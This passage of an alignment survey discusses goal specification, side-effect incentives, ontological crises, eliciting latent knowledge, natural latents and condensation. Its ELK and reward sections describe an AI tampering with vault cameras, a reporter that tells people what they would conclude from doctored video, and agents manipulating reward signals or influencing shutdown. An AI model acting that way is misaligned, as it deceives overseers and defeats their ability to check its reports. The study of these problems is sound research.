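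In the room, a designer could mark the wiring as delicate, so that the agent would gain nothing from rewiring the lamp but could still use the switch. This requires a graph with a node for wiring. With only switch and lamp as variables, the designer could instead ignore any effect on the lamp that doesn't pass through the switch, but that would also rule out connecting a battery, which the designer might be happy to allow. The probabilities alone don't determine the graph, because graphs with different arrows can fit the same joint distribution.

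*Human Control* (2023) describes a special case of these ideas, in which an agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction without trying to influence whether it comes. *MONA* (2025) applies the path criterion to a training method that rewards each action only for its immediate results and for an overseer's approval. Unlike an ordinary agent, an agent trained this way has an incentive to control only the state and rewards at the current step, not those at later steps.

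Removing a system's incentive to influence something doesn't remove the influence. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender system, treating users' preferences as the delicate part. Preferences still drifted, but less than under ordinary training, and without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The simulation assumes that users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their tastes. The method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be harmful, and stability is hard to prove. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) proposes a broader definition of an incentive to influence, because Farquhar and colleagues' definition would treat some of the influence that optimisation produces as accidental.

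The method also requires knowing how much of an action's effect passes through the delicate variables. For effects that take more than one time step, experiments can't determine this unless the designer makes further assumptions. The designer also has to choose the nodes of the graph before estimating anything. Farquhar and colleagues call this difficult in real settings, where it is "unclear how to carve up reality".

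### States nobody considered

A goal written as a sum assigns a utility to every combination of values, including ones its author never thought about. This is useful if the variables are additively independent. Suppose the person who values health and wealth considers only three cases: neither, health alone and wealth alone. Their utilities are 0, 2 and 1, so a sum gives 3 for having both, although the true value is 5. The sum still ranks the four states correctly, but not gambles between them. It assigns 1.5 to a 50–50 gamble between both and neither, the same as to a 50–50 gamble between health alone and wealth alone. The person would strictly prefer the first gamble, because its true value is 2.5.

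Bacchus and Grove note that people make a similar assumption when they state separate goals. If A and B are both goals, it is often reasonable to assume that achieving both is desirable unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. This is hard to turn into a rule, partly because goals stated in ordinary logical terms may not match the variables into which the model divides its states. A preference network requires weaker assumptions than a sum because it can leave two unfamiliar outcomes unranked relative to each other.

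The choice of variables also affects how a goal extends to new cases. Suppose the wiring in the room has always worked, so the room's owner has seen only (up, on) and (down, off). The owner prefers (up, on). With switch and agreement as the variables, the only one-variable goal that fits this preference is "switch up". With lamp and agreement, it is "lamp on". The two goals rank the familiar states identically, but if the wiring fails, "switch up" favours (up, off) and "lamp on" favours (down, on).

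Armstrong and Levinstein encounter a more dangerous version of this problem. They consider teaching an AI the concept of low impact in situations where a certain event hasn't happened, hoping the concept will also apply after the event. But the concept "nothing happens if the event doesn't occur, and a nuclear war starts if it does" fits the same situations equally well. This concept looks artificial, but they know of no easy way to exclude all such concepts. They compare the difficulty to Goodman's puzzle about grue and bleen.

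A goal written as a sum without a term for tidiness ranks tidy and untidy laboratories as equally good, rather than leaving the comparison open. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) studies stated goals that cover only some of the attributes people care about, when the attributes compete for resources. If the stated goal increases with every attribute it includes and optimisation settles on a final state, each omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. An office robot rewarded only for coffee and mail would therefore spend no effort on the laboratory if tidying it took time away from deliveries.

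A side-effect penalty can protect some of what the goal omits, because it penalises changes even to variables that nobody mentioned. It may stop the robot from making a mess, but it gives the robot no reason to clean up one that would have been there anyway. It also can't protect a distinction missing from the model. If the robot's states don't record tidiness, a tidy laboratory and an untidy one are the same state, and every goal or penalty defined on those states treats them alike.

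## Carrying a goal over to a model with different variables

A learning agent can replace its model. If the office robot acquires a model that distinguishes tidy laboratories from untidy ones, each of its old states splits into several new ones, and its goal doesn't determine how to value each new state. People have a similar problem when they give a goal to a system that already has its own model. In both cases, the goal refers to the variables of one model, but the agent plans with another.

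The translation is exact if both models distinguish the same states. The goal "lamp on" in a model whose variables are switch and lamp becomes "(up, *yes*) or (down, *no*)" in a model whose variables are switch and agreement. Translation is harder when the states don't match. Suppose the lamp is on or off in the old model but has a brightness from 0 to 10 in the new one. If the lamp has only ever been at 0 or 10, the old goal doesn't determine whether a lamp at 3 counts as on.

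### Ontological crises

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, says that an agent faces an ontological crisis when it upgrades its model and its goal is no longer well defined. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

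Designers can avoid the problem by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising a reward signal. But designers usually care about the agent's surroundings, and de Blanc points out that the signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

He instead looks for a map between the two models. Each model has a finite set of hidden states. For each action, a table T gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has tables T₀ and A₀, and the new model has T₁ and A₁. The two models must have the same actions and possible readings. The method has four steps.

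1. Define a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction. Despite the notation, φ⁻¹ need not be an exact inverse.
2. For each action, predict the new model's behaviour by translating a state into the old model, applying T₀ and translating the result back. The combined table φ⁻¹T₀φ should be close to T₁, and φT₁φ⁻¹ should be close to T₀.
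3. Do the same for the sensors, so that A₀φ is close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ is close to A₀. Choose the two maps that make the total mismatch as small as possible.
4. Give each new state the expected utility of the old states it maps to.

The mismatch is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small changes. It found several solutions that no small change could improve, and the best of ten runs gave the map below. The last column adds a different goal, standing in the third of the four original cells.

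| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as hoped. The goal of standing in the third cell carries over less clearly, because that cell was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and in the longer corridor these are different cells. The map gives full utility to the cell one step from the right end and half utility to the cell two steps from the left end, though nothing in the old model shows which one the goal's author meant.

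De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the cells at the ends. But the other model has only four states, too few to keep all five cells distinct, and the middle cell comes back as itself only 28% of the time and otherwise as one of its neighbours.

The method can also fail when the two models are identical in structure. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on how the states behave, not on their labels. Suppose an agent in the room sees only the lamp, and its only action is to flip the switch, which always changes the lamp too. If we exchange *up* and *down* throughout the model and leave the lamp alone, every transition and every sensor reading stays the same. The correct map and the map that exchanges the switch positions therefore fit equally well. The goal "lamp on" carries over correctly under either map, but the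 goal "switch up" might become "switch down".

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. With 20 binary variables in each model, a single map has about 1.1 trillion entries. He leaves open how to find maps between larger, structured models and what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change.

### Goals about things nobody observes

"Switch up" was vulnerable because the agent never saw the switch. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that most human values concern latent variables of this kind. He imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by asking him to rank possible worlds from pictures of them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. He probably wouldn't notice it in the pictures, so he would rank that world about as high as one without the genocide, even though he would prefer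 the latter.

His preference is therefore about the genocide itself, which is a variable in his model of the world, and not about the pictures or his estimate of what they show. This makes the preference hard to pass on to an AI, because the AI's model may have no matching variable. The person may also never have estimated the variable, since nobody works out every quantity their model defines, and the available data may not determine its value. A person's model can also be wrong. If someone wants the ghosts of their ancestors to be content, an accurate model won't contain the variable they care about, but they may still care about something related, such as whether people honour the dead.

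*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies the same difficulty in a system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. In the main example, the system protects a diamond in a vault by choosing actions whose predicted video looks good. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that the video still shows a diamond after a thief has taken it. The system may need to represent the tampering to predict that video correctly. The problem is to train a reporter, an added part of the system that truthfully answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

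One version of the problem uses two Bayesian networks. The person's network has a node for the diamond and arrows leading to what the cameras show. The predictor's network describes the same events with different and perhaps far more numerous variables. The person is asking about a node in their own network, but the relevant information is in the predictor's. A reporter could answer in two ways:

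- A direct translator works out the value of the person's variable from the values of the predictor's variables.
- A human simulator takes the predicted video, works out what the person would conclude from it using their own network, and reports that conclusion.

| What happens | Video shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays, cameras work | diamond | yes | yes |
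| Thief takes diamond, cameras work | empty stand | no | no |
| Thief takes diamond and tampers with cameras | diamond | no | yes |

People can reliably label only the cases they understand, and in those cases the two reporters agree. If people also label cases like the last one, they will get some of them wrong, and those wrong labels will favour the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed solution by looking for a conceivable case in which it fails. One proposal is to reward simple reporters, because simulating a person is complicated. But if the predictor's model is different enough from the person's, translating between the two could be even more complicated. Penalising reporters that use a lot of computation fails for a similar reason, because the translation might also be slower than the simulation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues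 worked, said in its announcement of the report that the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and that this is closely related to ontology identification.

### Natural latents

De Blanc searches for the best available translation, and Christiano and colleagues want to train one. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask which variables have a translation whatever the other model looks like. In their setup, Alice and Bob have models that give the same probabilities to observations with two parts, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which Alice's latent variable must be a function of Bob's.

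Their answer uses two properties:

- **Mediation.** A latent variable mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given that variable.
- **Redundancy.** A latent variable is redundant if X₁ alone determines its value and X₂ alone does too.

A natural latent has both properties. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated regions of the gas. We can measure the temperature accurately from either region, and once we know it, the details of one region provide almost no information about the details of the other.

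The switch in the room with two lamps mediates between the lamps, but it isn't redundant, because each lamp matches it only 90% of the time. We can measure the shortfall with entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable in bits. The switch's entropy is 0.97 bits, and seeing one lamp reduces it only to 0.46. Suppose instead that two walls, X₁ and X₂, have five such lamps each. Seeing either wall leaves only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the switch, so the switch is nearly a natural latent between the walls.

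#### Why a natural latent translates

The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Intuitively, a mediator must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and a redundant variable contains only shared information.

In the exact case, the value of a mediator M determines the value of a redundant variable R. Because R is redundant, R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. When M has any fixed value *m*, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal R, so R is independent of itself, which is possible only if R has a single value when M = *m*.

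Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent variable is a mediator, meaning that it fully explains the relation between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent variable is a natural latent, it is redundant, so Bob's determines it. If both are natural latents, each determines the other.

They also prove that no other latent variable has this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is fixed. He could equally use X₂. Alice's variable is a function of Bob's in both cases only if X₁ alone and X₂ alone each determine it, which is the definition of redundancy. Other variables may still happen to translate between two particular models, but Alice can't know this without knowing something about Bob's.

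A goal stated over a natural latent is therefore easy, in principle, to carry over to another model. If Alice's variable is a function g of Bob's, and her utility function is u, Bob can use u(g(his variable)).

#### Two batches of coin flips

Real cases are usually approximate, and Wentworth and Lorell work through one. Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000, X₁ and then X₂. She doesn't know the coin's bias (the probability that it lands heads) and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

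The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once we know it. Carol also computes the median of the first batch, which is the side that came up more often. This median is almost redundant, because the first batch determines it completely and the second batch nearly always has the same median. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median on average.

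Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips reveals the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. That range contains 6% of the possible coins, and each contributes up to 1 bit.

In the approximate version of the theorem, the uncertainty about the redundant variable given the mediator is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here the mediation error is zero, so the uncertainty about the median given the bias is at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Tracking the errors of the two batches separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.041 bits, which is below both bounds.

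The median isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the batches. Even if we know that heads was more common, we expect more heads in the second batch after seeing 950 in the first than after seeing 550. Anyone whose model explains how the batches are related can therefore work out which side the coin favours, but nobody can work out the coin's bias from the median alone.

The general error bound grows with the number of parts, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into larger parts. For 1,000 rolls of a die, two groups of 500 give a much better bound than 1,000 separate rolls.

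#### What Alice and Bob must already share

Natural latents don't always exist. In the original room, let X₁ be the switch and X₂ the lamp. All four combinations of their values have positive probability, so only a constant can be determined both by the switch alone and by the lamp alone. But a constant can't mediate between the switch and the lamp, because they are dependent.

Alice and Bob also have to divide the observations into the same parts. Suppose one switch controls lamps A and B, another controls lamps C and D, the lamps never fail, and the positions of the two switches are independent. If X₁ consists of lamps A and C, and X₂ of lamps B and D, the pair of switch positions is a natural latent. If X₁ instead consists of A and B, and X₂ of C and D, the parts are independent and the only natural latent is a constant. Two agents could therefore agree on the probability of every observation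 and still find different natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell call the shared division a crucial assumption, and usually picture the parts as separated in space or time. In the terms used here, the agents must already share a partial factorisation of what they observe, even though they need not share latent variables.

The assumption of equal predictions is also a problem for the vault. The predictor and the person need to make the same predictions about only some of the observations, but the predictor is useful because it can foresee things that the person can't. Redundancy also fails if X₁ and X₂ are the videos from two cameras and a thief can put a photograph in front of one of them, because that video then no longer determines whether the diamond is there. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee in the case that worries Christiano and colleagues.

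### Condensation

A natural latent contains only information that every part of the observations shares. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: A Theory of Concepts* (2025) also covers the remaining information. It studies how to store information so that one can answer typical questions by looking up only a little of it. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the idea with an information desk. The clerks have memorised nothing and rely on notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook that has at least one matching tag. The only quantity to minimise is the total length of the notebooks fetched.

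If a fact helps to answer several questions, it should go in one notebook with all of their tags, because the clerk would otherwise fetch several copies of it. For example, a notebook on differential equations would carry the tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. If a fact helps with only one question, it should have only that question's tag, so that the clerk doesn't fetch it unnecessarily.

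In the mathematical version, the questions are given variables and the notebooks are latent variables. Each given variable must be a function of the latent variables tagged with it. The score for a set of given variables is the sum of the entropies of the latent variables fetched for it. In the main version of the score, each latent variable's entropy is conditional on the latent variables that have all of its tags and at least one other, because the clerk always fetches those too. The score can't be less than the joint entropy of the given variables in the set. The condensation is perfect if the score equals that minimum for every set.

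*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then *cat* or *dog* if the topic is animals, or *hammer* or *saw* if it is tools, with equal probability. There are four bits of information, one for the topic and one for the choice of each word. The table compares four ways of storing them.

| Question | Minimum | Everything in one notebook | Each word separately | Topic tagged with all three words | Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only |
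|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Putting everything in one notebook keeps the total length as short as possible, so compression alone is no reason to reject it. But it wastes two bits on any question about a single word. Only putting the topic in its own notebook, tagged with all three words, uses the fewest bits possible every time.

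#### The objectivity theorem

Eisenstat's main result, the objectivity theorem, compares two condensations of the same given variables. For any set of given variables, each condensation has a group of latent variables whose tags include the whole set. If both condensations are perfect, each group determines the other. Kirchner notes that this agreement is cumulative, so two condensations can distribute information differently between a latent variable and those with more tags. An approximate version of the theorem allows imperfect scores, but its guarantees weaken as the scores rise above the minimum.

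The topic in Kirchner's example is also a natural latent, since each word reveals it and the words are independent given the topic. Condensation also has latent variables for the choice of each word and for anything that only two of the words might share. It differs, too, in what the agents start with. Demski says that Eisenstat avoids calling the given variables observations, because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme. The given variables can be any questions or concepts that the agents have in common. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski adds that the agents need only agree that these variables exist, not on every question about them. The agents still need a shared list of variables, so condensation can only extend agreement from some variables to others.

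Perfect condensation is also often impossible. Take the earlier example of two fair coins and whether they match. Any two of these three variables are independent, so no two share information, but together the three contain only two bits. If we keep a separate notebook for each variable, someone who asks about all three reads three bits when two would be enough. If we store only the two coins and tag both notebooks with "match" as well, someone who asks only about "match" reads two bits when one would be enough. The same happens with a coin if we store the other two variables and derive it from them.

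#### Objections and later work

Demski has several doubts about condensation as a model of thought. One is that it accounts for the work of retrieving information but not the work of computation. He also finds the rules about tags and simultaneous questions artificial, although the results depend on them. If visitors asked only one question at a time, the best arrangement would be a separate notebook for each answer, with no shared concepts.

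Another problem affects a version of the theory that uses strings of symbols instead of probabilities. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers 1,000 random bits, of which 70% are ones. Ideally, one notebook would record the 70% and the others would each hold a single bit. The best compression of the whole sequence takes about 881 bits, but a notebook for a single bit can't be shorter than one bit, so the separate notebooks take 1,000 bits and knowing the 70% saves nothing. Storing the bits in groups restores the saving, but then answering a question about one bit requires reading a whole group. Demski suggests using symbols of different lengths, so that a likely symbol can take up less than one bit, but he hasn't fully worked out this version.

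In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) looks for conditions loose enough to hold in interesting cases but strong enough to imply agreement. What he calls almost perfect condensation requires that any large enough selection of the given variables tagged to a latent variable nearly determines it, and that the latent variables satisfy approximate independence conditions. If the sets of tags also differ enough from one another, he expects the latent variables of two such condensations to match one-to-one. If they don't, each latent variable in one condensation is still determined by a small set of latent variables in the other.

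He regards these conditions as too strict for many natural cases. In a picture of a tree, one latent variable might describe the tree's overall shape and another the details of a branch. An observer who sees nothing near the branch may be unsure of the overall shape, but the theory requires the shape to be recoverable without that part of the picture. In a simpler example, one can summarise a random walk by its position at some intermediate time, then at a time within each half, and so on. Two people who choose different times will have no latent variable in common, yet a few of one person's positions give a good estimate of any of the other's. Eisenstat asks whether this few-to-one relation is the best one can hope for.

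Kirchner tried the score on neural networks, comparing sparse autoencoders with principal components and random directions. Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations using directions, only a few of which are active at once. On artificial data with seven planted yes-or-no concepts, the autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible improvement. It also did best on the openings of children's stories. Principal components did better on prompts that list five random words and then repeat the first. The shared concept in those prompts is which of 50 possible words came first, and a few broad distinctions convey more about a 50-way choice than a few single-word detectors do.

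On random passages from the web, no method saved more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner attributes this to his choice of positions in the passage as the given variables, since the fifth word of one random passage has no special relation to the fifth word of another. He also acknowledges that he hasn't tested the objectivity theorem, which would require checking whether two good representations contain the same concepts. The results support using the score to compare representations, but they don't show that trained networks converge on the same variables.

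### Valuing events instead of states

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski questions the assumption that a goal is a function on complete states of the world. Demski recommends a framework developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and utilities to events. An event is something that may or may not be true, such as "the lamp is on". Its utility is how good the agent expects things to be if it is true.

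The utilities of different events have to fit together. For any events A and B where the probabilities are defined,

U(A) = P(B | A) × U(A and B) + P(not B | A) × U(A and not B).

Suppose "lamp on" has utility 1 and "lamp off" has utility 0, whatever else is true. With the room's original probabilities, "switch up" has utility 0.9 and "switch down" has utility 0.1. "Agreement" has utility 0.54/0.9 = 0.6.

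An ordinary utility function assigns numbers to complete states, and the utility of an event is an average of those numbers. In Bolker's version, any event that isn't impossible can be divided into smaller ones, so there are no complete states to assign numbers to. The four-state room therefore illustrates the averaging rule but not the whole framework. A variable can still be a partition of the possibilities into events, but no finite list of variables with finitely many values can pick out a single complete state.

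This removes one source of ontological crises. An agent can value lit lamps without defining "lit lamp" in terms of particles or listing the ways particles could be arranged. If it later learns that lamps have a brightness, "lamp on" is still an event, and the event's utility can stay at 1 while the agent works out how to value dim and bright lamps.

The Jeffrey–Bolker framework also allows goals that nobody could compute from a complete history. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button eventually, on any day in an endless future. If nobody ever presses it, no finite part of the history proves this, so a program that reads the history can't always determine the utility. The agent only needs consistent expectations about events such as "someone presses it this week".

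The averaging rule doesn't determine how to extend a goal to new distinctions. If a lit lamp is bright 75% of the time and dim otherwise, the agent could give both bright and dim lamps a utility of 1. It could also give bright lamps 1.2 and dim lamps 0.4, since 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1. Both choices preserve the original utility of "lamp on", but an agent that controls a dimmer would be indifferent to brightness under the first and would turn the lamp up under the second.

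The rule also helps only while the old events remain in the new model. De Blanc's agent could keep the event "this region is at 20 degrees" when it adopts quantum physics, but it would still have to work out that event's probability under the new model. If it discards the old events, it needs a map from them to the new ones, just as it needed a map between states. A person also needs such a map to give a goal to an AI whose events differ from their own.

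An observer also can't always recover an agent's beliefs from its preferences. Suppose we multiply the agent's probability for each state of the room with the lamp on by 1.21, and for each state with the lamp off by 0.71. The probability that the lamp is on rises from 0.58 to 0.70. If we also reduce the utility of "lamp on" from 1 to 1/1.21, or about 0.83, the agent ranks every event exactly as before, so an observer can't tell from that ranking whether the agent thinks the lamp is 58% or 70% likely to be on.
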